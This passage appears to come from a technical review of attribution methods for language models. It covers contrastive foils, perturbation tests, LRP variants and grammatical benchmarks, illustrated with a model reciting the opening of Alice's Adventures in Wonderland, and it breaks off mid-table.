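A researcher can also ask why a model produced one output instead of another, known as the foil. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", and it predicted "barking". Ordinary attribution scores in such cases usually favour the last token, here "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". "Dog" stood out when they asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" stood out when the foil was "walking".

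The contrastive target is simply the difference between two logits, $z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{foil}}$. LRP and Gradient×Input divide up this difference just as they would divide up one logit, and each word's score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. Suppose the words of the *Alice* passage have these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Word | bank | sofa | ran | bank − sofa | bank − ran |
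|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| sister | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| sitting | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| on | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| the | 4.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| **Sum** | **11.0** | **9.0** | **−2.0** | **2.0** | **13.0** |

When the method explains the logit of "bank" alone, the two function words rank first. They raise the logit of "sofa" by the same amount, so they cancel in the difference between the two logits, leaving "Alice" and "sister". If the foil is "ran" instead, "the" ranks first again because a verb can't follow it. All these rankings come from the same model, text and method.

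Contrasting the output with a foil might also have made it unnecessary for Dinh and colleagues to exclude the last token of each passage from LXT's list. If that token scored so highly mostly because it determines the next word's part of speech, a foil with the same part of speech would have removed much of its score.

Yin and Neubig also tried thousands of foils for the same target and grouped those that produced similar scores. The groups often followed grammar. With "he" as the target, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. In a sentence about general relativity, "relativity" was important when the target was "black" (presumably the start of "black holes") and the foils were other colours. So attribution can pick out a content word when the foils are as grammatical as the target.

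Ten graduate students then guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time without scores, 64.0 per cent with Gradient×Input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. The gain is small, and it measures how useful the scores are to people rather than how faithful they are.

People often have a foil in mind without saying so, and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that the explanation may address a different one. A person who finds "had" absurd on a list for *Alice* is probably wondering why the model recited this book rather than another, but a plain logit involves no comparison with another book.

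### When shared words don't cancel

A word's score cancels exactly only if the word raises both outputs by the same amount. If "the" added 4.0 to "bank" and only 3.0 to "sofa", it would keep a score of 1.0 and rank above "sister". Function words with large scores can therefore stay near the top even when they raise one noun only slightly more than the other. Markers can also keep high scores. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to the difference between a wrong token and a correct one. The opening marker and other special tokens still often received so much relevance that the researchers excluded them when scaling the scores.

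A foil can also cancel the effect of an important word. "Rabbit" is as much a part of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as "bank" is. If "Alice" raised both equally, its score would be zero, even if it was the word that made the model recite the book. A foil used to find words that identify a book should fit the sentence but not belong to the book's text at that point or to its usual vocabulary.

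Such a foil may not exist. Tan and colleagues studied mistakes by small Qwen models on four benchmarks and required that replacing the wrong token with the foil led the model to continue correctly. This left usable pairs for 17 to 41 per cent of the mistakes, depending on the benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, the main reason for excluding cases was the lack of a suitable foil. Finding a foil is easier for memorised text, because the target comes from the book and the foil only has to be a plausible next word.

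The choice among plausible foils may matter less than the example with "ran" suggests. For each of 12 mistakes, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils, and on average 7.51 of the ten words that most favoured the wrong token stayed the same. The foils all had to make sense at the same point in the text, so this doesn't show that a verb foil and a noun foil would give similar results.

A contrast changes attribution scores very little when there are few possible outputs. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and contrastive scores in text classifiers. With two sentiment labels, the correlation between them was above 0.99, probably because evidence for "positive" is already evidence against "negative". With five medical occupations, it was between 0.74 and 0.78 for GPT-2 models and about 0.9 for RoBERTa models. The scores were also more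 alike when a classifier was more certain. A model reciting a book is very certain, so a contrast might change its scores less than one would hope. But evidence can be shared among far more outputs in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens than in a set of five occupations, and Eberle and colleagues expect contrasts to be more useful in text generation.

### Three targets for a memorised passage

For the *Alice* passage, the target could be the logit of the next token ("bank"), the whole 40-token continuation, or the contrast between that continuation and a different one that is equally good English. Dinh and colleagues don't say which output LXT explained. LXT normally starts from a single logit, so the simplest reading is that they used the first token after each passage. In that case, the Llama 2 7B list for *Alice* is based on 78 predictions, out of the 3,120 tokens that the model recited correctly.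 Zhang and colleagues found that 122 tokens make up 40 per cent of all text, so if the passages ended at typical points in English text, about 31 of the 78 predictions would be of very common tokens such as commas and "of". It would not be surprising if grammatical words helped to predict those.

To cover the whole continuation, a researcher can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

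Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the continuation before token $t$. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used this target for answers to multiple-choice questions and scored only the tokens in the prompt. They also excluded punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in the dispute over function words it would rule out commas before measuring them.

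A longer target doesn't necessarily raise the scores of names. Every word the model generates has to fit the sentence, but only some depend on a particular character or object. Suppose "sister" scores 3 at the step that produces "bank" and zero at the other 39, while "had" scores 0.2 at every step. Averaged over the continuation, "sister" gets 0.075 and "had" gets 0.2, even though "sister" scored much higher at the step where it mattered. This bias toward words like "had" is weaker if the method scores only prompt tokens, because by the twentieth token most of the nearby grammatical context is in words the model has generated.

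That restriction is a drawback when studying memorised text, where the prompt ends wherever the researcher chose to split the book. Once the model has written "bank", that word may help it recall the rest of the sentence as much as "sister" does. A researcher looking for memory cues may therefore want to credit generated words, even though doing so would be a mistake in a study of how a prompt causes an answer.

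The steps also don't count equally. The gradient of the log-probability is $(1 - p_w)$ times a contrast between the word and the average of its alternatives. For a method that starts from this gradient, a step at which the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 has twenty times the weight of one at 0.99, if the contrasts are equally large. In a recited passage, where most probabilities are close to 1, the scores would come mainly from the few words the model was least sure of. Raw logits would not give these steps the extra weight. Integrated Gradients weights the steps by how far the log-probability rises from the baseline, which favours steps that produce rare words. If "the" rises from 5 to 90 per cent, it contributes about 2.9, while a "bank" that rises from 0.001 to 90 per cent contributes about 11.4.

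The contrastive target for the passage is

$$\log p(\text{memorised continuation} \mid x) - \log p(\text{fluent alternative} \mid x)$$

The book continues "bank, and of having nothing to do". An alternative of similar length and structure might be "sofa, and of having nobody to talk to". The attribution scores of prompt words that support the shared structure should largely cancel, while those of words that favour Carroll's version should remain. The alternative could come from a model that had never seen the book. Tan and colleagues leave contrasts between phrases to future work. Such contrasts are difficult in practice because a longer alternative would usually have a lower total log-probability just from containing more tokens, and because the tokens after the first different word are predicted from different prefixes in the two continuations.

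Even a good contrast wouldn't isolate what the model has memorised. If the prompt mentioned a river, the word "river" would favour "bank" over "sofa" even in a model that had never been trained on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A contrastive target identifies tokens that favour one wording over another, and some of those tokens may matter because of the model's ordinary knowledge of English.

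### A clear question with several answers

Specifying the question doesn't guarantee that a method will answer it correctly. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, give an example in which nothing about the question is unclear. The function is $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, and the task is to divide its value between the two inputs. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ the value is 10, and with a baseline of zero where a method needs one, their formulas give:

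| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient×Input | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Shapley values rank $x_1$ first, and the other two methods rank $x_2$ first. They disagree because the term $x_1 x_2^2$ depends on both inputs, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. Memory cues may often work like this. If "Alice" and "sister" trigger the passage only when both are present, a list of single-word scores has to split the credit by some convention, even if the target is better defined.

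Methods also disagree about real models. In one example from Tan and colleagues, a prompt asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma anyway. They used three methods to explain why it chose the comma over "and". A plain gradient method highlighted words like "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Across 60 mistakes, changing the model's choice required masking an average of 1.7 top-ranked tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with constant attention and 3.7 with the gradient. All three methods were explaining the same choice, so the gradient method was just worse at finding the words that affected it. Admoni and colleagues found a similar disagreement for whole answers. They trained models to give explanations that relied on the same prompt words as their answers, and the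 improvement under one attribution method didn't carry over to another.

Some questions also cannot be answered with a list of input words. One Qwen model wrote a wrong digit while estimating $1.0175^{20}$, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the error may require tracing the calculation inside the network. Input scores are similarly limited when a model recalls text from a memorised book, because the prompt can contain cues for that text but not the text itself.

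The view that everything depends on the question could be used to defend almost any odd list of words, since almost any list answers some question. But researchers can test it on the passages Dinh and colleagues used. They could run LXT once on the logit of the next token and once on the difference between that logit and the logit of a fluent foil, combining the scores in the same way both times. If the choice of target explains the odd list, "had", "in" and "could" should rank lower in the second run, and names and distinctive nouns should rank higher. If the function words stay at the top, either LXT is scoring them wrongly or they help the model choose Carroll's words.

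## Whether perturbation tests can tell the two kinds of token apart

Perturbation tests, the usual check on attribution scores, remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how much the output changes. A large change shows that the model relied on those tokens, but not what it used them for. A model may use "the" to write an English sentence and "Alice" to recite a particular book, and removing either token could change the output a lot.

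### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These tests all track a number $f(x)$, such as the probability or log-probability of the original output given the input $x$. A deletion test removes tokens in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records $f$ after each step. The results form a curve, which drops steeply if the ranking is good. The usual summary is the average drop over $K$ steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

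$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scoring tokens. An insertion test starts from an empty input and puts the tokens back, highest-scoring first, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early.

Researchers also run the deletion test in the opposite order, removing the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should leave the output intact for longer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to models of gene activity, compares the areas under the curves from the two orders and treats a larger difference as a sign of a more faithful explanation. It also uses this measure to choose the LRP rules for each model, so the chosen rules will naturally score well on it.

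Comprehensiveness and sufficiency look at one set of top-ranked tokens, $T_k$, instead of a whole curve. As Shilpika and colleagues define them,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

A high comprehensiveness means that the output changes a lot when the top tokens are removed, and a low sufficiency means that it changes little when only those tokens are kept. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of the output remains, so in that paper a low comprehensiveness and a high sufficiency are good.

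The opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* shows what these measures can miss. The probabilities are invented:

| Input | Probability of "bank" | Likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| The full passage, ending "by her sister on the" | 0.90 | bank |
| Without the last "the" | 0.02 | the |
| Without "Alice" and "sister" | 0.30 | sofa |
| Only "Alice", "tired" and "sister" | 0.01 | a comma |

Comprehensiveness is 0.88 for "the" and 0.60 for "Alice" and "sister" together, so a method that ranks "the" first scores higher. But removing "the" only delays the answer by one step, because the model writes the missing "the" and then "bank". When the two nouns are removed, the model no longer reproduces the passage and predicts a piece of furniture instead. Letting the model write freely and searching its output for the rest of the passage would avoid this mistake, though removing other function words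 could still leave a sentence that the model can't continue properly.

Sufficiency tests have the opposite problem. A list of only content words will usually fail them, because a model can't continue three bare words as if they were a sentence, even when those words help it recall the book.

A token therefore counts in these tests whenever removing it changes the output, so a method can pass without identifying any content words. Nguyen's deletion results have the same limit, since deleting either kind of token could have produced them.

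Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a prompt in which one word affected the wording of the output but not the answer. The prompt contained a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the right year, 1997, but its reply was muddled. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave the same year in a clear reply. A test that measured whether the output kept its original wording would rate the label as important, although the model took the date from the text in both cases.

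### Four ways to remove a token

"Removing" a token can mean several things, and each of them changes something besides the word itself.

| Way of removing it | What the test measures | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | the output without the word or its place in the sentence | grammar, and the distance between the words on either side |
| Mask it with a neutral token | the output when the place remains but the word is unknown | the model may react to the neutral token |
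| Replace it with a likely alternative | the output with a similar word in its place | the new word has a meaning of its own and may suggest another text |
| Block attention to it | the output when other positions can't read from it | attention moves to other tokens |

Blocking attention has the advantage of leaving the text unchanged. AtMan, a method cited by Achtibat and colleagues, suppresses tokens in the attention weights instead of in the input. But a block that covers only some layers or heads leaves the information available elsewhere, since other positions may already have gathered it. Setting keys to zero, as Dinh and colleagues did, doesn't reliably reduce attention.

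Whether a test deletes or replaces tokens could decide its result. Deleting "on" breaks the sentence, whereas replacing it with "upon" hardly changes anything. Replacing "Alice" with "Emma" keeps the sentence intact but removes the only character's name in it. A researcher who deletes tokens may find that function words matter most, while one who replaces them may find that names do, even with the same model and passage.

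### AttnLRP and positional LRP

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 and tested it by perturbation on the language models Llama 2 and Flan-T5 and on an image transformer. They reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives, and that Integrated Gradients did not work well on large transformers.

A year later, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, used AttnLRP as the standard to beat. They argued that it leaves out word position, because it treats the rotation of queries and keys, which marks position in Llama models, as a constant. Bakish and colleagues instead treat the rotation as a second input at every layer. The rotation $P_{i,k}$ of token $i$ in layer $k$ receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. The token's final score adds this to the relevance of its embedding $E_i$, counting only positive amounts:

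$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^+ + \sum_k \sum_{d'} R(P_{i,k})_{d'}^+$$

They tested the method on models that classify IMDB film reviews and on Llama 3 8B without further training. The table gives the results of adding tokens back in order of relevance. AUAC measures how strongly the model supports its original answer as tokens are added (higher is better), and AU-MSE measures how far the outputs are from those for the full text (lower is better).

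| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | AUAC | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | AU-MSE | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | AUAC | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | AU-MSE | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | AUAC | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | AU-MSE | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token on Wikipedia | AUAC | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
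| | AU-MSE | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

Adding positional relevance improved both measures in all four rows, but only slightly for next-token prediction, the task closest to reciting a book. The 51.41 per cent improvement in AU-MSE that Bakish and colleagues claim for TinyLlama comes from the version with positions only. The full method's improvement is 39 per cent. In a companion test, which removes the least relevant tokens first, AttnLRP did slightly better than the full method on TinyLlama's AU-MSE, 4.030 against 4.082.

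The companion test is nearly the same test, because keeping the top 30 per cent of the tokens produces the same input as removing the bottom 70 per cent. Both measure sufficiency, because they keep the highest-ranked tokens until last. Bakish and colleagues also removed the most relevant parts first, but only on images. In that test, the full method did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, although it had done better in all six when they removed the least relevant parts first.

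Surprisingly, the positions-only column nearly matches AttnLRP or beats it, even though it leaves out all the relevance that reaches the word embeddings. A good result in these tests therefore isn't evidence that a method has found the right words. The words still affect the positions-only scores, because the relevance of a rotation depends partly on how well the token's key matched a query, and the key depends on the word.

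Crediting position can raise the score without moving any names or nouns up the ranking. The next token depends heavily on the few tokens just before it, and attention heads often give more weight to those tokens because they are close. If positional relevance moves "on" and "the" up the ranking, an insertion test restores them early, so the model's prediction recovers early and the curve improves. A ranking by closeness to the end of the text would show how much of the improvement this explains, but Bakish and colleagues didn't include one.

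Some of the improvement also comes from how the method adds up relevance. Without the separate, positive-only sums for each layer, the AUAC for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, which is below AttnLRP's.

Bakish and colleagues prove that older LRP rules can be unfaithful, using an example that separates a word from its position. Their model has two tokens, no softmax, attention that depends only on distance, and a value that is the same constant for every word. The older rules give both tokens a relevance of zero, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful because the tokens' positions determined the output. However, zero is a good score for the first word itself, since replacing it with any other word leaves the output unchanged. Deleting the first token does change the output, because the model then has nothing to attend to at that distance. Both tests are valid, but replacement measures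 the effect of the word and supports the zero, while deletion measures the effect of having a token at that position and supports giving the position relevance.

### Comparisons on generated text in 2026

When a model generates text, a researcher has to decide what counts as keeping the output. Shilpika and colleagues tracked the model's score for a fixed response. They compared their own attribution score with five other methods on seven prompts and six small models, from 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The five included Gradient×Input, occlusion, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered prompts, and ReAgent, which swaps tokens for plausible alternatives. They report that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. But seven prompts is a very small sample, and their deletion test replaces tokens instead of deleting them, which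 suits their attribution score because it is also defined by replacing tokens.

Rezaee and colleagues warn against this kind of circularity. They worked with whole sentences. Models wrote short biographies from lists of facts, and each attribution method had to pick the facts behind a given sentence. The researchers then generated or scored the output again with only those facts, and with all the others. They report the gap between the two results, so higher is better. These are the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B:

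| Method | Information it uses | Gap in log-likelihood | Gap in entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | the facts and the biography | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| LIME | new outputs for altered prompts | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Rezaee and colleagues' interpreter | a network trained on the model's outputs | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Random choice | nothing | −0.180 | −0.244 |

Log-likelihood measures whether the model would still produce the same words. Entailment, judged by a separate model, measures whether the new biography implies the original sentence. Text matching, which looks for facts that resemble the sentence without using the language model, ranks first of the four methods by a wide margin on log-likelihood but third on entailment. It probably does so well on log-likelihood because the biographies copy names and dates from the facts. Once a birth date is removed from the prompt, the model has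 no source for it, so the date's probability drops sharply.

Text matching isn't necessarily wrong here, because if a model copies a date, the fact that contains the date is the source. But the result shows that a method can do extremely well on a perturbation test by exploiting a regularity of the task, without any information about how the model works. For the same reason, Rezaee and colleagues used only entailment to compare methods that have access to the model's internals. Methods that compute their scores from token likelihoods have an advantage if the test also uses token likelihoods.

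Rezaee and colleagues' entailment measure discards the judging model's "neutral" output and compares only entailment with contradiction. A new text unrelated to the original sentence can therefore still get a fairly high score, which may be one reason the gaps are small. The methods also keep different numbers of sentences. For methods that use the model's internals, Rezaee and colleagues kept every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are practically always positive, so this rule keeps nearly the whole prompt, while the random baseline keeps only a few sentences. Keeping more sentences makes it easier to reproduce the output, even if the ranking is poor.

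Removing whole sentences keeps the remaining text grammatical, but it can't separate content words from function words because every sentence contains both.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The main objection to perturbation tests is that models learn from ordinary text, and a passage with a third of its words missing isn't ordinary. If the output changes, the model may have relied on the missing words, or it may just handle damaged text badly. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, note that such inputs can undermine the explanations that depend on them. The problem grows along the curve as more words are removed. Bakish and colleagues calculate their areas from 10 to 90 per cent of the tokens, so about half of each area comes from texts missing more than half of their words.

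Perturbation tests can show that an attribution method works better than chance. All methods are tested on the same damaged inputs, so a ranking that beats a random order must contain some information about the model. But the tests don't help to compare content words with function words, because removing each kind damages the text differently. Removing the function words from a passage leaves something like a telegram, while removing the content words leaves "was to very of by her on the". There is no reason to expect a model to perform equally well on both.

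**Retraining after removal** makes text with missing tokens normal for the model. Researchers remove the same tokens from the training data, train a new model and measure how much worse it is, as O'Connor and Andreas did with types of word. Each ranking under test needs its own new model, which is impractical at the size of Llama 2. The new model can also learn to rely on whatever is left, so the test measures which words carry information that nothing else supplies, not which words the original model used. The test would be nearly useless for a memorised book. A model trained on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without the names would memorise that version, and its ability to recite it would not show whether the original model needed the names.

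Models trained with masking, such as BERT, have seen many inputs with masked words, so masking a moderate number of words doesn't give them an unusual input. The models that recite novels were trained to predict the next token, and most have no mask token. A researcher could add one through further training, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. But this would produce a different model, and it might weaken the memorization that the experiment is meant to study. The researcher would have to check that the new model still recites the same passages, and even then it might rely on different cues.

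**Plausible replacements** keep the text natural and don't change the model. Conti and colleagues swap a token for its nearest neighbour among the embeddings, so that "ashamed" becomes "embarrassed". Shilpika and colleagues average over the whole vocabulary, which takes a lot of computation because a prompt of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256 give about 6.4 million variants. They suggest considering only the most probable ones in future. A replacement can also be too close in meaning. If the prediction depends only on the general sense of "ashamed", "embarrassed" will work just as well, and the test will miss a word that mattered. In a memorised passage, the most plausible token in a given place is often the original, so the researcher has to exclude it and accept a word that fits less well.

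### Word frequency as a confound

A further difficulty is that replacements don't change every word by the same amount. Conti and colleagues took a BERT model that classifies film reviews, replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours and measured how far the input's embeddings moved. They divided the words into ten groups by frequency and sampled up to 50 sentences for each. Replacing rarer words moved the embeddings further. In a separate analysis of 500 texts, the tokens whose replacement moved the embeddings least were mostly punctuation marks and numbers.

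Conti and colleagues suggest that rare words carry more meaning and have fewer close neighbours. The lack of close neighbours seems a sufficient explanation. At the embedding layer, changing one token changes only one position, so the shift is roughly the distance between the word and the neighbour that replaces it, whatever the sentence. The shift therefore reflects how far apart words are in BERT's embedding space, not how much the model's output depended on the word. Conti and colleagues didn't measure changes in the output, and they tested only BERT.

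Even so, the finding matters when comparing "caterpillar" with "had". Content words are rarer on average, so replacing them is probably a bigger intervention. If the output then changes more, the model may depend more on content words, or the intervention may just have been bigger. In Dinh and colleagues' experiment, frequency had the opposite effect, because a list of common words altered many more positions than a list of rare ones. Word frequency can therefore favour either kind of word, depending on the experiment's design.

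### Matched controls and damage to unrelated text

A better experiment would compare each set of high-scoring tokens with a control set of low-scoring tokens from the same passages, and alter both in the same way. The controls should match the tokens under test in four respects:

- **Number.** The sets should cover equally many positions in the text, counting each occurrence of a word.
- **Frequency.** The words should be about equally common in ordinary English, so that a replacement changes them by similar amounts.
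- **Part of speech.** A noun should have a noun as its control and a preposition a preposition, so that both removals do similar harm to the grammar.
- **Position.** The tokens should be equally far from the word that the model has to predict.

Matching is difficult for the most common words, because no other word is as frequent as "the". The solution is to use another occurrence of the same word as the control. A high-relevance "the" can be compared with a low-relevance "the" elsewhere in the passage, provided that their distances are similar. Both then have the same frequency and part of speech, so any difference in effect must come from what that particular occurrence does.

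These controls show whether a method picks the right tokens within each class of word. They don't show what the model needs the tokens for. To find that out, a researcher also has to alter text that the model has not memorised and measure the damage there. Suppose that two sets of tokens have these effects, with both scores starting at 1 (the numbers are invented):

| | Fall in recall of the book | Fall in performance on unrelated text | Difference | Ratio |
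|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Set B | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 11.7 |

An ordinary perturbation test would rank set A higher, because altering it has the larger effect on recall. But altering set A does almost as much harm to text unrelated to the book, so most of its effect probably comes from damage to the model's general ability to write. Altering set B has a smaller effect, but almost all of it is specific to the book, as one would expect of memory cues.

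A is also the stronger intervention, so comparing the two at equal recall would be fairer. If A's two effects shrink in proportion, altering few enough of its tokens to lower recall by 0.35 would still lower unrelated performance by about 0.29, roughly ten times as much as B does.

The choice of unrelated text could spoil the experiment. If set B consists of names like "Dinah" and "Dormouse", most other texts don't contain them, so altering every occurrence would change nothing and B would look specific to the book without having been tested. The unrelated passages should contain the same words about as often as the book does. A new story about a girl called Alice and a cat called Dinah would work. Names also help a model predict new stories, so altering them there should do some damage. The experiment should test whether altering them does much more damage in the memorised book.

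Achtibat and colleagues' work on individual neurons illustrates what a specific effect looks like. Phi-1.5, a small language model, continued "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and they used AttnLRP to find a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched off a neuron linked to cold and strongly amplified one linked to sweets, the model wrote fluently about a candy store instead. This was a single prompt, and amplifying a neuron linked to sweets is bound to produce text about sweets, but deleting "the" from the prompt would have had quite a different effect.

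A specific effect shows that words help the model recall a text, but those words need not be content words. If altering function words such as "to be or not to be" stopped a model from reciting *Hamlet* but didn't impair its predictions on other text, those words would be memory cues. A name is a content word, but it could fail the test if the model used it mainly to choose between "he" and "she" in any story.

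## Whether attribution finds the right word when the answer is known

Grammar sometimes determines which word should decide a prediction. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. A researcher can check, without deleting any words from the sentence, whether an attribution method gives "keys" a high score.

### Subjects and verbs

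Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of about 29,000 such cases from an older dataset of Wikipedia sentences. In each sentence, one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number, called attractors, stand between the subject and the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would often be wrong. GPT-2 and Llama models received each sentence up to the verb, while BERT models, which fill gaps in a text, also received the rest. The attribution method explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, here "are" minus "is", so words that only signal that a verb is due should largely cancel. The correct answer is the verb's subject, which Arras and colleagues located with spaCy, an automatic parser. Llama-3.2-1B predicted the right form in 95.4 per cent of cases and GPT2-small in 91.9 per cent, and the results include only correct predictions.

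Suppose that a method gives these scores (the numbers are invented):

| The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

The pointing game counts a success if the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens, as "keys" is here. Mean reciprocal rank averages the reciprocal of the subject's rank across sentences, and for this sentence the reciprocal is 1/2. Relevance mass accuracy is the subject's share of the positive relevance, here 1.2 out of 3.6, or a third. So a method can succeed at the pointing game even if a function word ranks first and most of the relevance falls on other tokens.

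Arras and colleagues also tried a measure on which the subject should get a positive score and every other token a zero or negative score. AttnLRP got 0.38 on Llama-3.2-1B, while random scores got 0.50. They blame the measure, since other words can also support the right verb form.

The pointing game gave these success rates:

| Method | BERT base | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
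|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient×Input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

Random scores do fairly well outside BERT because the inputs are short. The median Llama input is nine tokens long, so two random picks find a one-token subject 22 per cent of the time. AttnLRP does far better than random on Llama-3.2-1B, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.814. Together with the pointing-game result, this means that the subject ranked first in roughly 67 to 74 per cent of cases.

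So LRP can single out a content word when that word decides the output, which counts against the idea that it favours function words whatever the model is doing. But the subject is then both a content word and a token that predicts the output, so the benchmark can't show which property gave "keys" its score.

The result is also compatible with LXT's odd list for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Even in its best case, on Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP assigned only 38.7 per cent of the positive relevance to the subject. Dinh and colleagues also summed scores over many passages, which favours words that recur in most of them. So a method could find the right noun every time and still produce a list with function words at the top.

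### Doubts about the subject as the answer

The parser's subjects are not always content words. Arras and colleagues mention a few sentences whose subject is "I" or "you". SpaCy also normally labels "that" as the subject of "bark" in "dogs that bark", so some of the correct answers may be relative pronouns. The parser may also have sometimes chosen a different subject from the one in the older dataset. In the five sentences where Llama-3.2-1B preferred the right form most strongly, the subject is the token just before the verb, so no attractor can come between them. A method could succeed on such sentences just by giving the last token a high score, as LXT regularly did on the *Alice* passages. Arras and colleagues don't report how common these sentences are. Separate results for nouns followed by an attractor would show how much AttnLRP's success depends on sentences without one.

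Errors in a benchmark's answers can change the results a lot. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar benchmark for ALTI-Logit but took the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to another verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT2-small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the corrected answers.

The corrected answer key is still based on grammar, not on the model's behaviour. In "These keys to the cabinet", the model could tell from "these" that the subject is plural, but the benchmark would count a high score for "these" as a mistake. If replacing "keys" with "key" in the original sentence made the model switch to "is", that would confirm that it used the noun.

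The best method also depends on the model family. ALTI-Logit leads on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, while on BERT base AttnLRP ties with the size of the gradient. Arras and colleagues could not explain this, since the models have mostly similar components, but the marker that opens a Llama input may be part of the reason. In their example sentences, ALTI-Logit gave the marker a lot of relevance, and a marker that always scores highly takes up one of the two places in the pointing game. The results for constant attention fit this. On Llama-3.2-1B it put the subject among the top two in 69.0 per cent of cases, but its mean reciprocal rank of 0.533 means that the subject ranked first in at most 38 per cent. Scoring the methods again without the marker would be an easy check, though it may not remove the whole difference, because GPT-2 can treat the first word of a text in much the same way.

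### Facts and reading comprehension

Recalling a fact is more like reciting a book than choosing a verb form is, because the model has to supply something it learned in training. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the words "Eiffel Tower" determine which city is correct, while "in the city of" indicates that the answer is a city. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on factual sentences from Known 1000 that a model could complete correctly, and on SQuAD v2.0, in which the model answers a question about a paragraph that contains the answer.

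LTP takes the output vector of the target token and passes it backwards through the network. To score each input token, it multiplies the vector that reaches that token's position by the token's embedding. With the default settings, LTP splits credit equally between the two factors of a product and treats the softmax as AttnLRP does, so its scores should be practically the same as AttnLRP's. The main comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, but LTP's results provide indirect evidence about LRP.

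Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of chosen tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer. Disruption tests comprehensiveness and is the probability that remains without the highest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. Recovery tests sufficiency and is the probability with only those tokens, so higher is better. Both are averages over different numbers of tokens. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include these:

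| Method | Facts: disruption | Facts: recovery | Reading: disruption | Reading: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
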